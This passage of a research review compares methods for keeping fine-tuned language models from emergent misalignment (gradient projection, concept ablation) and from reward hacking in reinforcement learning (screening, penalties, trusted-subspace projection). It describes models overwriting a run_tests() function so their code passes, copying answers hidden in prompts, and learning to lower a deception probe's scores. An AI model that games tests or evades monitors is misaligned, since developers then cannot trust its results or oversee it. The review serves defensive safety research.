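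GRASP's zero misaligned answers out of 800 is a strong result next to 59.1%, though most of that 59.1% consists of incoherent answers. Among coherent answers, the rates are 0.0% and 4.0%, and CAFT's better version had already reached 0.5%, or about four answers in 800. GRASP's advantage over CAFT is clearer in the coding score.

### Bad medical advice and political drift

The second experiment fine-tunes a much smaller model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, for one epoch on 7,049 conversations with subtly wrong medical advice. The goal is again to teach the model a narrow bad habit without making it broadly misaligned, so the task score, from 0 to 5, measures how well its medical answers follow the instructions used to produce the dataset.

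| Method | Misaligned, coherent answers only | Misaligned, all answers | Task score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 2.7% | 2.5% | 2.28 |
| GRASP's direction, removed from activations in training | 1.3% | 1.1% | 2.85 |
| GRASP's direction, removed from activations in use | 0.3% | 0.3% | 1.18 |
| GRASP | 0.5% | 0.6% | 2.28 |

GRASP cuts misalignment by about four fifths without changing the task score. Removing the same direction from a finished model's activations lowers misalignment slightly more, but the model then refuses 65 of the 800 general questions and properly engages with only a third of the medical ones. Removing it from activations during training gives the highest task score but about twice GRASP's misalignment. Because the misalignment rates are so low, the differences between them come from a few dozen answers at most.

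The third experiment uses text that people wrote. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues drew on a collection of posts in Reddit finance forums, selecting 2,385 documents that GPT-4o had classified as right-leaning and 1,022 as neutral. They trained the same small model on this mixture, then had it continue texts about healthcare, immigration, gun control and other political topics. A judge scored each continuation 1 if it leaned right, 0 if it leaned left and 0.5 if it was neutral or mixed. The original model averaged 0.336. Ordinary fine-tuning raised the average to 0.473. GRASP raised it to 0.397, less than half as large an increase. On a prompt about the proper role of government, the model with ordinary fine-tuning wrote that "some legislators are trying to force all Americans into socialism". The GRASP model wrote about security and property rights and made no such accusation.

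The capability result is harder to interpret because fine-tuning on Reddit posts made the model worse at the task. On a scale from 0 to 5 for the substance of its financial advice, the original model scored 1.69, the ordinary fine-tuned model 0.77, and the GRASP model 0.99. GRASP prevented some of the decline, but by this measure a developer would do best not to fine-tune at all.

This is also the one experiment in which filtering was possible, because GPT-4o had already labeled every document. The 1,022 neutral documents were only a sample of those available, so a filtered dataset could have been as large, or nearly as large, as one with right-leaning posts. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues did not train on a filtered dataset. The dataset they used also does not fit their first assumption well, since nearly a third of the examples should have little or none of the slant.

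### Re-encoding along new directions

The labeled-direction results are the paper's best evidence about leakage. The share of all answers that were misaligned rose from 1.0% after one epoch to 9.8% after two, although the projection blocked the same direction throughout. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues conclude that the model learned to encode the persona in new directions. This is possible because projection removes one direction from a space with millions of dimensions, while the persona still helps the model fit the training data. If any other change to the weights also makes the malicious code more probable, later gradients will push toward it.

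Projecting out the labeled direction left 3.3% of coherent answers misaligned at the end of the second epoch, barely below the 4.0% under ordinary fine-tuning. Misalignment in coherent answers matters most, and by then the method was preventing very little of it.

Another explanation is that one epoch was too short for much misalignment to develop. The model had made only 72% of the ordinary gain in the coding task by then, and the paper gives no misalignment rate for ordinary fine-tuning after one epoch. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, saved the model every few steps while training on insecure code and found that misalignment usually comes late. In the seven runs where it appeared, the model had on average learned 93% of the task by the last checkpoint without statistically significant misalignment. To tell the two explanations apart, someone would have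 to look for the persona elsewhere in the weights or activations, which the GRASP experiments don't do.

Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026), in *BLOCK-EM*, did look. They use a sparse autoencoder, a second network that splits a model's activations into tens of thousands of separate features. They select a few features that make the original model misaligned when raised and make a misaligned model behave better when lowered. During fine-tuning, a penalty applies whenever one of these features moves further in the harmful direction than in the original model:

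L = L_task + λ Σ max(0, change in the harmful direction)²

Across six kinds of bad data, the penalty reduced misalignment by an average of 93% and the narrow skill by an average of about 4%. But the misalignment returned with prolonged training. Copying activations between models to locate its source revealed signs that it had moved to other features or layers.

GRASP's misalignment stayed at zero through three epochs. One possible reason is that it takes a separate pair of vectors from each matrix's weight change, while the labeled method starts from a difference in activations. The two methods therefore differ in more than their use of labels. Three epochs on 6,000 examples is not very long, and the paper doesn't report results for longer training.

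### How Adam lets the component back in

Part of the blocked direction itself can also return to the update, because GRASP projects the gradient before the AdamW optimizer scales each parameter's update separately. How much returns depends on how uneven the scaling is.

Suppose the blocked direction is n = (0.6, 0.8) and Adam's running average of the projected gradients is m = (0.8, −0.6), so their dot product is zero. If Adam multiplies the first entry by 1 and the second by 2, the update is (0.8, −1.2) and its dot product with n is −0.48. With multipliers of 1 and 1.1, the dot product is only −0.048. *Model Compression with Exact Budget Constraints via Riemannian Manifolds* (2026) derives the general limit:

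leak ≤ ‖m‖ ‖n‖ × (largest deviation of a multiplier from a common value)

In the example, using the average multiplier as the common value gives limits of 0.5 and 0.05, close to the actual leaks. If the multipliers are all equal, nothing leaks. Uneven multipliers are the more likely cause of the leaks, because GRASP projects from the first step of its final run. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues instead attribute the leaks to averages that Adam built up before projection began.

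LoRA can also let the removed direction back into the weight update, even without Adam. A plain gradient step on its two thin matrices, B and A, changes their product ΔW by about −η(G′AᵀA + BBᵀG′), which can have a component along uvᵀ even when G′ has none.

To measure the total leak in the medical experiment, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues calculated what share of each matrix's final change lay along the blocked direction:

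ρ = |uᵀΔWv| / ‖ΔW‖

Across 196 matrices, ρ averaged 0.718 after ordinary fine-tuning and 0.015 after GRASP, a 49-fold reduction. The highest value for any matrix after GRASP was 0.061. Adam therefore undoes very little of the projection, at least over one epoch. A developer who needs an exact guarantee could project the update after Adam has computed it. *Geometric-disentangelment Unlearning* (2025) instead builds Adam's scaling into the dot product, so that the projection is orthogonal in the geometry the optimizer uses.

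However, a low ρ is not evidence against re-encoding, because ρ would be just as small if the persona had moved to the second singular direction.

### Concept ablation fine-tuning

Helena Casademunt and colleagues introduced concept ablation fine-tuning in 2025. It starts by finding directions in a model's activations that represent the unwanted concept, either with principal component analysis, which finds the directions of greatest variation, or with a sparse autoencoder. During fine-tuning, it removes each such direction d from the activations h at chosen layers:

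h′ = h − (h·d)d

Later layers then receive no information along d, so they can't learn to use it. Earlier layers receive no gradient through d, so they can't learn to write to it. The developer turns the ablation off after training. *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (Drake and Eberstadt, 2026) reports that the method reduced misalignment from fine-tuning on insecure code about tenfold on Qwen2.5-Coder-32B and about sixfold on Mistral-Small-24B.

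Gilligan-Lee and colleagues object that ablation removes the concept itself, when the problem is only its new link to the task. Suppose a pretrained matrix has a component uᵀWv = 3 that the model legitimately uses, and ordinary fine-tuning would raise it to 5. GRASP holds it at 3. Ablating u from the activations removes the whole contribution during training, so the model has to learn the task without it.

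The reported results favor GRASP, but the comparison is uneven. In the two small-model experiments, the version that ablates activations does so at 10 of 28 layers, while GRASP edits the gradients of all 196 matrices.

In an experiment on another model, however, gradient projection had almost no effect on misalignment. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* reports tests on Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, trained to give reckless financial advice. The persona directions came from the original model, which read the same text presented first as a reckless speaker's words and then as a careful speaker's. Projecting these directions out of the weight gradients left 26.6% of answers misaligned, compared with 26.7% without the projection. Removing them from the activations throughout training lowered misalignment from 27.7% to 0.0%, and it was still only 0.02% after a second epoch.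 Removing random directions instead left it at 27.5%.

Intervening on activations succeeded in reducing misalignment, but the model also stopped giving reckless financial advice, the narrow behavior it was supposed to learn. The score for that behavior comes from the same alignment scale as the misalignment rate, so it would fall after any general improvement in alignment. Even so, no intervention in the paper greatly reduced misalignment while preserving the narrow behavior.

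The failure with gradients is broadly consistent with the GRASP results. The labeled direction also came from activations, and projecting it out of gradients prevented little misalignment among coherent answers after two epochs. The direction that represents a persona in the activations may differ from the direction in which training changes the weights to produce that persona. GRASP avoids this problem by taking u and v from the weight change.

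Another test in the same paper is harder to reconcile with GRASP, because its directions did come from weight changes. The test projected eight output directions, taken from the updates of three other misaligned models, out of the gradients in a new run. The share of the new update that lay in those directions fell from 17.1% to 0.08%, so Adam reintroduced almost none of what the projection removed. But misalignment fell only from 22.6% to 20.9%, which shows that a developer can block a direction almost completely and change the behavior very little. GRASP might still have worked, because the test's directions came from other models' training runs and its projection covered two matrices in each layer instead of seven.

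Drake and Eberstadt provide some support for taking directions from the same data. In a model trained on bad medical advice, removing that model's own persona direction from its activations reduced misalignment from 21% to 10%, while removing a direction taken from an insecure-code model did not reduce it. They also tried ablation during training, on Qwen2.5-32B with insecure code. Across three runs, 0.8% to 2.0% of coherent prose answers were misaligned, compared with 5.1% to 10.0% when they ablated a random direction.

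Subtracting a persona direction during training can also increase misalignment. Drake and Eberstadt trained all the parameters of Qwen2.5-7B on bad medical advice and subtracted a fixed amount of the persona direction from its activations at each step. Misalignment rose from 24% to 50%, and from 19% to 28% on the 32-billion-parameter model. They suggest that the optimizer compensated by moving the weights further toward the persona. Projection sets the component to zero without pushing past it, so it need not have the same effect.

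### Missing comparisons

Simpler methods, most obviously early stopping, might do as well as GRASP. In Schreiber and Goldstein's seven runs, the last safe checkpoint had learned 93% of the task on average, close to the 97% of the gain that GRASP kept, and early stopping takes one shortened run. But their runs used different models, and in two of them the last safe checkpoint had learned only 75% and 87% of the task. Early stopping also requires a test for the misbehavior, so it can't help with a problem nobody has thought to look for.

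Another option is to change the prompts. Drake and Eberstadt added a sentence to the training prompts that presented the insecure code as a legitimate security exercise. Misalignment fell from 4.75% to zero in 800 answers, though the share of insecure code also fell, from about 28% to 10%.

The GRASP experiments also lack a random-direction control, which would show how much of the benefit comes from restricting the weights at all. They do not compare projection with a fixed, tuned penalty on uᵀΔWv, the kind of baseline that matched PCGrad. The paper reports no repeated runs with different random seeds.

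The assumption of a single persona direction may also depend on LoRA. Drake and Eberstadt took the weight change from full fine-tuning on medical advice and kept only its largest singular terms. Misalignment grew steadily as they kept more terms, so no single direction accounted for it. One version of GRASP removes several directions, choosing how many from the largest gap between neighboring singular values, but none of the three experiments uses it.

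The most important untested case is a simple task. To satisfy their assumptions, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues chose three datasets that each cover many subtopics. Other research suggests that the top singular vectors often represent the task. *Watch the Weights* (2025) uses them to detect the main capabilities that fine-tuning adds to a language model. *From Weights to Concepts* (2026) examines fine-tuned versions of CLIP, a model that matches images with text. In a version trained on photographs of flowers, the top singular vectors corresponded to concepts such as "alpine flowers", which GRASP would have removed even though the developer wanted the model to learn them.

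Gilligan-Lee and colleagues respond that their theorem gives no guarantee in such cases and that a developer can inspect the vectors before removing them. But the algorithm projects out the top direction whether or not the assumptions hold, and a large gap after σ₁ shows that one direction dominates but not that it is the unwanted one. Inspection also brings back some of the human judgment that the method was meant to avoid. To see how GRASP behaves when the task has few directions of its own, one could test it on a dataset that pairs an unwanted persona with a very simple task, such as always answering in French.

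## Screening flagged attempts in reinforcement learning

GRASP works on a dataset that is complete before training begins. In reinforcement learning, a developer must handle unwanted samples as the model produces them. The simplest option is to filter them out, which is called screening in this setting. Wong and colleagues compared screening with penalties in their coding environment, where a model can pass by overwriting the tests. They published initial results in December 2025, with three runs of each setup, and a larger study in November 2026, with ten runs of each. In the initial results, screening harmed the model's coding skill slightly less than penalties but allowed more hacking.

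### The test-overwriting loophole

The experiments train Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on 992 medium and hard problems from LeetCode, a website of programming exercises. The model answers without writing out any reasoning first, and solves about 20% of the problems before training. Every prompt includes the name of the function that will evaluate the answer, run_tests(), but not the fact that the model can replace this function by defining another with the same name. The reward is 0.5 for code that compiles, plus another 3 if it passes the tests, even if the model wrote those tests itself.

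Wong and colleagues also run the original tests on every answer to find out which answers work. They count an answer as a hack if it passes the model's own tests but fails the original ones. Some answers that overwrite the tests are therefore not hacks, either because the solution is correct or because it fails the tests the model wrote.

In the 2025 experiments, the original model hacked or tried to hack in only 0.09% of its answers. When trained without a monitor, it found the loophole after 80 to 100 steps. By the end, it hacked 79% of the time on test problems, and another 14% of the time it gave a correct solution but still overwrote the tests.

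### Monitors, screening and penalties

The original tests provide a perfect monitor for these experiments. A real developer would not have one, since anyone who knew about the loophole could close it. The 2026 study therefore also uses two realistic monitors. One is a probe that reads the model's activations and was trained on examples of deception unrelated to coding. The other is a judge, the much larger model Qwen3-235B, whose instructions describe reward hacking in general but not this loophole. On labeled coding answers, the probe caught 51% of hacks and wrongly flagged 10% of the other answers. The judge caught 67% and wrongly flagged 3.5%.

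Screening removes a flagged rollout from its group before GRPO computes the group's mean and standard deviation, and it sets the rollout's policy gradient to zero. The rollout still counts toward a separate loss term that keeps the model close to its original version. The standard penalty instead subtracts 3, the full reward for passing the tests, from a flagged rollout's reward, so a hack the monitor catches earns no more than a failed attempt.

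### Advantages in a group of 16 rollouts

Suppose the model makes 16 attempts at a hard problem and produces 14 failures, one correct answer and one hack. All 16 compile, so the 0.5 reward for compiling cancels out. The remaining reward is 3 for the correct answer and the hack and 0 for each failure, which gives a mean of 0.375 and a standard deviation of 0.99. The correct answer and the hack therefore have the same advantage, (3 − 0.375) / 0.99 = 2.65, and training reinforces them equally.

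With a perfect monitor, screening leaves one correct answer among 15 rollouts and raises its advantage to 3.74. In the lower half of the table, the group has 15 failures and one hack, and screening leaves no gradient.

| Treatment | Correct answer | Hack | Each failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| **14 failures, 1 correct answer, 1 hack** | | | |
| No intervention | 2.65 | 2.65 | −0.38 |
| Screening | 3.74 | discarded | −0.27 |
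| Penalty of 3 | 3.87 | −0.26 | −0.26 |
| Penalty of 6 | 2.83 | −2.83 | 0 |
| **15 failures, 1 hack** | | | |
| No intervention | – | 3.87 | −0.26 |
| Screening | – | discarded | 0 |
| Penalty of 3 | – | 0 | 0 |
| Penalty of 6 | – | −3.87 | 0.26 |

In the second group, a penalty of 3 also leaves no gradient, because it makes the hack's reward equal to a failure's. A penalty of 6 produces a gradient that pushes strongly against the hack, but it slightly reinforces 15 wrong answers and doesn't help the model learn to solve the problem. This is signal starvation, but the intervention is not really the cause, because the group contained no correct answer and would have had no gradient with the loophole closed either.

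Screening and penalties differ more when the monitor makes mistakes. Suppose all 16 attempts are honest failures and the monitor wrongly flags one. Screening drops it, and the other advantages stay at zero. A penalty of 3 gives the flagged failure an advantage of −3.87 and the others 0.26, so the model learns to avoid an answer that was no worse than the rest. If the monitor wrongly flags the only correct answer in a group of failures, both methods leave no gradient. This mistake matters most on hard problems, where a group rarely has a second correct answer.

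### What projection could recover

A typical hack in this environment consists of a wrong solution and a test function that checks nothing. When it is the only rollout to pass, its advantage of 3.87 applies to the entire answer, so the gradient reinforces both parts. Projection could remove the part of the gradient that teaches the model to overwrite tests, but the rest would still teach it to write the wrong solution. To prevent this, the developer would also have to correct the reward, and then no rollout would pass and the advantage would be zero. Discarding such a hack therefore removes nothing that would help the model solve the problem.

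Projection helps much more when an attempt solves the problem and also overwrites the tests. If the other 15 attempts fail, this one again has an advantage of 3.87. Training on it unchanged teaches the model both behaviors, while screening it out discards the only correct solution in the group. Exact projection would keep the useful part of the gradient and remove the rest. Since the hack here occupies its own lines of code, a developer could get a similar result by leaving those lines out of the loss. That would be harder in the medical chat environment, where agreement with a patient's wrong diagnosis can be spread throughout the answer.

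Overwriting the tests hides whether the solution works, so the developer may not know which flagged answers are correct. In the 2025 experiments, 93% of the unmonitored models' test answers tried to overwrite the tests, but only 14% of all test answers did so and also contained a correct solution. Applying projection to all the answers that tried to overwrite the tests would have preserved a correct solution in about one case in seven and reinforced wrong code in most of the others.

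### Screening and over-screening in the 2025 experiments

In the 2025 tests with a perfect monitor, hacking stayed at about 0% with penalties but rose to 0.9% with screening. Both methods also led to better coding performance than training with the loophole closed. The researchers were surprised by this and suggest that the model trained without the loophole might have been trying to interfere with its evaluation in hard-to-detect ways, or that hacking might be associated with poor reasoning in general.

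The small amount of hacking under perfect screening came from answers that the monitor was right not to flag. A correct solution that also overwrites the tests by definition isn't a hack, so it stayed in the batch and earned a large advantage. The model therefore kept learning to overwrite tests. When it overwrote the tests but got the solution wrong, the result was a hack. The monitor discarded these hacks, but that did not discourage the model from overwriting tests.

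The researchers also tested less accurate monitors, including perfect ones whose labels they flipped at random. Models trained with screening scored 2.3 percentage points higher on coding than models trained with penalties, after adjustment for monitor accuracy (95% confidence interval 0.3 to 4.3). But with the same number of runs for each method, four screening runs and one penalty run ended with hacking rates above 20%. When the monitor was a judge that flagged nearly all hacks but also many honest answers, two of the three models trained with screening learned to hack.

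In one run with a probe, screening failed because it discarded too much. The probe's accuracy was high at first but then fell sharply, and the probe eventually flagged more than half of all rollouts. Discarding them shrank the effective batch, so each hack the probe missed had more influence on the update. Hacks soon made up the vast majority of what the model learned from. The researchers warn that hacks can come to dominate training within a few steps, even when the monitor remains accurate.

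GRPO's normalization makes this worse. In a group of eight hacks and eight failures, each hack has an advantage of 1, for a total push toward hacking of 8. If the monitor catches seven of the hacks and screening discards them, the remaining hack's advantage rises to 2.83. Screening therefore removes 88% of the hacks but reduces the total push toward hacking by only 65%.

A penalty of 3 does only a little better in this group. The missed hack has an advantage of 3.87 and the seven caught hacks have −0.26 each, so the total still favors hacking by 2.07. A penalty of 6 brings the total to −5.0, which disfavors hacking. The researchers found the same weakness in a run where the monitor was 90% accurate. A hack earned 0.5 when the monitor caught it and 3.5 when it didn't, so it averaged 0.8, compared with 0.5 for an honest failure. They calculate that raising the penalty to 4 would have lowered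 the average to −0.1, but would also have punished wrongly flagged answers more severely.

### Ten runs of each setup in 2026

The 2026 results are less favorable to both methods. Perfect screening failed in four of ten runs, again because it kept answers that overwrite the tests but do not count as hacks. These runs lasted 400 steps instead of 200, which may have given the habit more time to spread. A filter that removes every instance of a behavior can still fail if it keeps a closely related one. In another example, from Azarbal and colleagues, GPT-4o-mini learned to hack from the reasoning in honest solutions.

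A model can learn to defeat a realistic monitor during training. When Wong and colleagues applied standard penalties with the probe or the judge, most runs still ended in hacking. The models' average coding performance was slightly above the original model's with the judge and slightly below it with the probe. Simulated monitors with 70% or 90% accuracy did as well as the realistic ones or better, even when the realistic ones had been at least as accurate before training. The simulated monitors made their mistakes at random, so the model had no consistent weakness to exploit.

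Wong and colleagues measured whether training had changed the model's activations in a way that hid hacks from the probe. They ran the same text through the original and trained models and compared the probe's scores, which range from 0 to 1. The score dropped by an average of 0.24 after training with the standard probe penalty, but did not drop after training with screening. This is probably because a penalty rewards unflagged answers over flagged ones within the same group, which gives the model a direct incentive to lower the probe's score, while screening removes the flagged answer from the comparison.

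Screening still did not prevent all hacking when probes flagged the attempts, because the probe missed some hacks from the start and the model learned from those at full strength. When judges flagged the attempts, screening had no benefit over penalties.

Strengthening the penalty is not a clear improvement either. Across the setups, monitors that contributed more to the reward suppressed more hacking (a correlation of −0.65), but the probe's scores also drifted more. In the most extreme setup, which doubled the penalty's weight and made its size proportional to the probe's score, 40% of runs collapsed into answers that made no serious attempt at the problem. Wong and colleagues also tested the probe on known hacks after a penalty run that showed no hacking, and found that the share it caught had fallen from 89% to 48%. A developer who wants to keep using a probe after training therefore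 has a good reason to prefer screening, even if it blocks fewer hacks.

Wong and colleagues recommend screening with probes and setting the threshold low, so that they also catch many attempted hacks. This seems to risk screening out too many legitimate answers. At a lower threshold, the coding probe caught 88% of hacks instead of 51%, but it also flagged 40% of the answers that weren't hacks. If a group has only one correct answer, and the probe flags it as often as other answers that aren't hacks, screening has a 40% chance of discarding it. The reported solve rates are averages over the whole test set, so they don't show how much the model lost on the hardest problems.

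Heavy screening did surprisingly little damage in the medical chat environment. The probe there caught 75% of hacks and wrongly flagged 48% of other answers. Combined with easier training questions, the probe reduced the hacking rate by 22.4 percentage points, to the level of a model trained without the loophole, and lowered performance by 1.2 points. The original model answered 56% of the easier questions correctly, so most groups probably had enough correct answers even if screening removed half of them. In the biography environment, a probe with the same improvements reduced hacking by only 9 points, and screening slightly weakened the result. A stronger judge with a lower threshold, used as a penalty, reduced hacking there by 86.2 points.

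The conclusions have become more cautious with each version of this work. *Mitigating Reward Hacking with RL Training Interventions*, which covers the coding and medical environments, reports that the best interventions matched loophole-free training without significantly more hacking. In an earlier conference version of the 2026 paper, Wong and colleagues reported that better monitors reduced hacking in the other environments from 70–100% to 0%. The November paper reports that only some interventions returned hacking to pre-training levels, and that none fully removed it without affecting performance. It also tests only one small model, and larger ones may behave differently.

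### Problem difficulty and hacking

Using easier training problems prevented hacking better than many of the monitors did. Wong and colleagues compared three datasets of 992 problems each. On average, the original model could solve 20%, 38% and 49% of the problems in them. Without a monitor, the model learned to hack in every run on the hardest dataset and in 60% of runs on the easiest, where hacking also began about 70 steps later. Runs with a probe or judge penalty followed the same pattern.

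The GRPO advantage may explain this. In a group with eight correct answers, seven failures and one hack, the hack's advantage is only 0.88 instead of 3.87, and each correct answer has the same advantage as the hack. The model can then improve its reward by solving more problems, and a rare hack has little influence on the update.

Difficulty also determines whether a penalty works, so a monitor can be good enough for a dataset on average while hacking remains the best strategy on its hardest problems. With a monitor of 90% accuracy and a penalty of 3, a hack earns an average reward of 0.8. Wong and colleagues calculate that an honest attempt earns about 1.25, assuming that the model solves 35% of problems and the monitor wrongly flags 10% of honest attempts. By their calculation, an honest attempt earns less than a hack on any problem that the model solves less than 20% of the time.

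Wong and colleagues extended the unmonitored runs on the easiest dataset to 800 steps to check whether easier problems only delayed hacking. Hacking and performance barely changed. Training on easier problems also did not make the models worse at hard ones. On a shared test drawn from the harder problems, models trained on the easiest dataset scored about 4 points higher than those trained on the hardest, even among runs that hacked. In these runs, at least, training on the harder problems mostly taught the models to cheat.

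### Restoring the signal on hard problems

A developer who wants the model to learn to solve hard problems can't leave them out. Groups without a gradient are common even when there is no hacking, and researchers have proposed several remedies. *Train Less, Learn More* (2026) reports a correlation of −0.86 between the share of problems on which every rollout fails and a model's relative performance. The correlation doesn't prove that the missing gradient causes poor performance, because a weak model also fails more often.

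The best-known remedy is dynamic sampling, from *DAPO* (2025), a training system by ByteDance and Tsinghua University. It discards every group in which all the answers are right or all are wrong, then samples more problems until the batch is full. Adding this step to a 32-billion-parameter model's training raised its score on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, from 42 to 50. Dynamic sampling could also refill the batches that screening shrinks, if the developer applies it after screening. If it came first, it would keep a group of 15 failures and one hack, because the hack appears to succeed. Screening would then remove the hack, and the 15 remaining failures would provide no gradient.

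However, dynamic sampling replaces the lost groups with other problems, usually easier ones if the model failed the originals. In *Reinforce-Ada*, Xiong, Ye and colleagues (2025) object that a model can never learn to solve difficult problems if the system keeps discarding them. They argue that many of these problems are within the model's reach. A model that solves a problem 10% of the time will fail all eight attempts 43% of the time, and all 16 attempts 19% of the time. One small mathematics model they tested solved 26.5% of problems on the first attempt but 81.3% within 256 attempts.

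Their method therefore gives hard problems more attempts. One version estimates how often the model solves each problem and divides the attempts accordingly, while another keeps sampling until it has enough successes. Training reached the same performance up to twice as fast on the same total number of attempts. But if there is a loophole, extra attempts also give the model more chances to find it. Suppose that on a hard problem the model produces a correct answer 1% of the time and a hack that the monitor misses 1% of the time. If sampling stops at the first answer that passes as correct, that answer will be a hack half the time. *Learning from Hard Prompts* (2026) carries a similar risk, because it increases the advantage of rare correct answers to hard problems and would do the same for a rare hack that the monitor misses.

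Nie, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Starvation in Binary-Reward GRPO*, change the advantage formula instead. They trained Qwen3.5-9B on school mathematics with groups of only four rollouts. In one logged run, 69% of the groups had no gradient, mostly because every answer was wrong. They replaced the group mean with a fixed reference, which gives each correct answer an advantage of 1 and each wrong answer −1, regardless of the other answers in the group. Accuracy after training was 73.8%, compared with 28.4% for the usual method and 25.5% for the original model. With groups of eight, the gap between the two methods was much smaller, at 85.8% compared with 81.7%.

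A fixed reference could help against reward hacking in some ways. If the developer counts a flagged hack as a wrong answer, it always has an advantage of −1, even when every other attempt fails. An undetected hack has an advantage of 1 instead of 3.87. But Nie and colleagues tested the formula on problems with known answers, where there was no loophole like run_tests() to exploit. An undetected hack would also still be the only attempt with a positive advantage in a group of failures.

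Another approach makes the hard problem temporarily easier. *Max Out GRPO Signal* (2026) gives the model the beginning of a reference solution and adjusts the length of that excerpt until the model succeeds at a chosen rate. The model can then learn from many problems that previously produced no gradient. In a coding environment with a loophole, this might also reduce hacking, because an occasional hack would be compared with correct answers as well as failures. Nobody appears to have tested the method in such an environment, and it requires a reference solution for every hard problem.

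## Choosing a direction for projection in reinforcement learning

Screening and penalties need only a monitor that can distinguish hacks from honest attempts. Gradient projection also needs a direction in the model's parameters, which is harder to find in reinforcement learning. GRASP treats the largest part of a trial run's weight change as the unwanted persona, but in reinforcement learning that part may be the skill the developer wants. *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models* (2025) reports that the leading singular direction of the weight change follows a nearly straight path during training. In some parts of the model, a linear fit to that path matches reasoning accuracy almost perfectly.

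A developer could instead learn directions from clean data and keep only those, or derive a hacking direction from examples and remove it. Researchers tried both approaches in 2026.

### Keeping only a trusted subspace

Deng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, keep the clean directions. They first compared a clean training run with one that learned to hack, measuring how far the leading direction of each weight change turned between steps 20 and 80. In the clean run, the cosine similarity between the directions at those two steps averaged about 0.8. In the hacking run it was about 0.2 lower, and in some layers it fell below 0.1. They conclude that hacking begins when training leaves the path of honest learning. But the direction might turn just as sharply in a model that learned a second legitimate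 skill partway through training.

Their method, trusted-direction gradient alignment (TDGA), has three stages:

1. Fine-tune the model for a few steps on clean examples.
2. For each weight matrix, compute the singular value decomposition of the change, and keep the K leading output directions u₁ to u_K with their singular values σ₁ to σ_K.
3. During reinforcement learning, replace each matrix's gradient G with

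G′ = Σ αᵢ uᵢuᵢᵀG, where αᵢ = σᵢ / (σ₁ + … + σ_K)

The method keeps only the part of the gradient that would change the layer's output along the chosen direction. It does not restrict which inputs the layer responds to.

A plain projection would set every αᵢ to 1. TDGA's weights add up to 1 instead, so only its rank-1 version is a plain projection. With more than one direction, the weights also shrink the update. Suppose K is 2, the trusted directions are the first two axes, and their singular values are 3 and 1. Plain projection would turn a gradient column of (2, 2, 3) into (2, 2, 0). TDGA turns it into (1.5, 0.5, 0), which is 44% shorter than the plain projection and leans toward the first direction. With ten equal singular values, TDGA would shrink every component along the trusted directions to a tenth of its size.

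Shrinking the update has the same effect as lowering the learning rate, which could delay hacking by itself. The Adam optimizer would cancel most of a uniform reduction but would also weaken the restriction. In the rank-1 case, Adam's sign-based first step moves the output along the signs of u₁ instead of along u₁. If the entries of u₁ are normally distributed, the two directions are about 37 degrees apart.

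### A test with disguised answers

The test uses a loophole from *Is It Thinking or Cheating?* (Wang, Joshi and colleagues, 2025). Every mathematics prompt includes the correct answer, disguised as a problem ID, so the model can copy it and write plausible reasoning around it. Wang, Joshi and colleagues identify these hacks by replacing the ID with a wrong answer and checking whether the model then fails. In their experiments, a much larger model that read the reasoning detected the hacks with an F1 score of only about 0.7 (F1 combines precision and recall, and 1 is perfect). Filtering is difficult here because the loophole is in every prompt and the hacks look like solutions, so this is where projection should be most useful.

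Deng and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on 24,379 of these problems, with eight rollouts per problem. The table shows the true reward, measured without the loophole.

| Method | After 1 epoch | After 2 epochs | Peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.190 | 0.00 | 0.505 |
| Gradient regularization | 0.39 | 0.00 | 0.509 |
| Sharpness-aware minimization | 0.44 | 0.00 | 0.525 |
| TDGA, rank 1 | 0.516 | 0.514 | 0.522 |
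| TDGA, rank 5 | 0.518 | 0.529 | 0.530 |
| TDGA, rank 10 | 0.532 | 0.510 | 0.541 |

Ordinary training reached the hacking regime, with a training reward near 0.9, within about 50 steps. Projection with rank 1 did not reach it within 400 steps, while ranks 5 and 10 began hacking at about step 200. The reported batch settings imply 256 problems and 2,048 rollouts per step, so two epochs end at around step 190. The two-epoch scores for ranks 5 and 10 therefore come from just before those runs began to hack, and only rank 1 has been shown to avoid hacking for longer.

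Stopping ordinary training at its peak would have given a true reward of 0.505, at most 4 points below TDGA's best. But unlike TDGA, this approach requires a loophole-free test to determine when to stop, which a developer who doesn't know about the loophole doesn't have.

The two rival methods in the table favor flat optima, where small changes to the weights make little difference to the reward. In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) do this by penalizing the length of the gradient, which prevented a small model from fooling a language model judge. They acknowledge that their theory doesn't rule out a flat optimum that is wrong. Copying an answer from the prompt may be such an optimum.

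TDGA's advantage over these methods suggests that the direction of the update matters. To confirm this, Deng and colleagues would need to test a random subspace of the same rank and, separately, a lower learning rate. They also don't report the true reward of a model trained without the loophole, so we can't calculate how much capability TDGA retained. They didn't try filtering, either by screening rollouts or by continuing to train on the clean data that TDGA already requires.

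### What a narrow subspace could cost

In a matrix with 2,048 output directions, rank 10 keeps less than half a percent of them, so a gradient pointing in a random direction would keep about 7% of its length under plain projection. Rank 10 was evidently enough to learn from mathematics problems, probably because the clean data was similar. But Deng and colleagues tested only mathematics, and an honest solution to a very different task could have most of its gradient outside the subspace. That would cause signal starvation even if the monitor made no errors.

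The nearest evidence is from Ye, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Implicit Reward Overfitting and the Low-rank Dynamics in RLVR*. They took models trained with reinforcement learning and kept only the leading singular term of each weight change. Earlier work had found that this preserves nearly all the improvement in reasoning, but it lowered other scores in most of the models. For a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, instruction-following fell from 53.4 to 46.7, general knowledge from 86.5 to 83.4 and safety from 86.6 to 82.2. These losses may overstate the harm from restricting changes to a narrow subspace. Ye and colleagues also scaled the remaining term up to the length of the whole change, so some of the damage could come from moving the weights too far in one direction.

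They also trained models while discarding all but the leading term every ten steps. Training reward was much lower than usual, but accuracy on new problems was almost the same. Restricting the update may therefore mostly lose reward that doesn't reflect real skill, which would favor TDGA. However, these models scored markedly worse on a safety benchmark than models trained normally.

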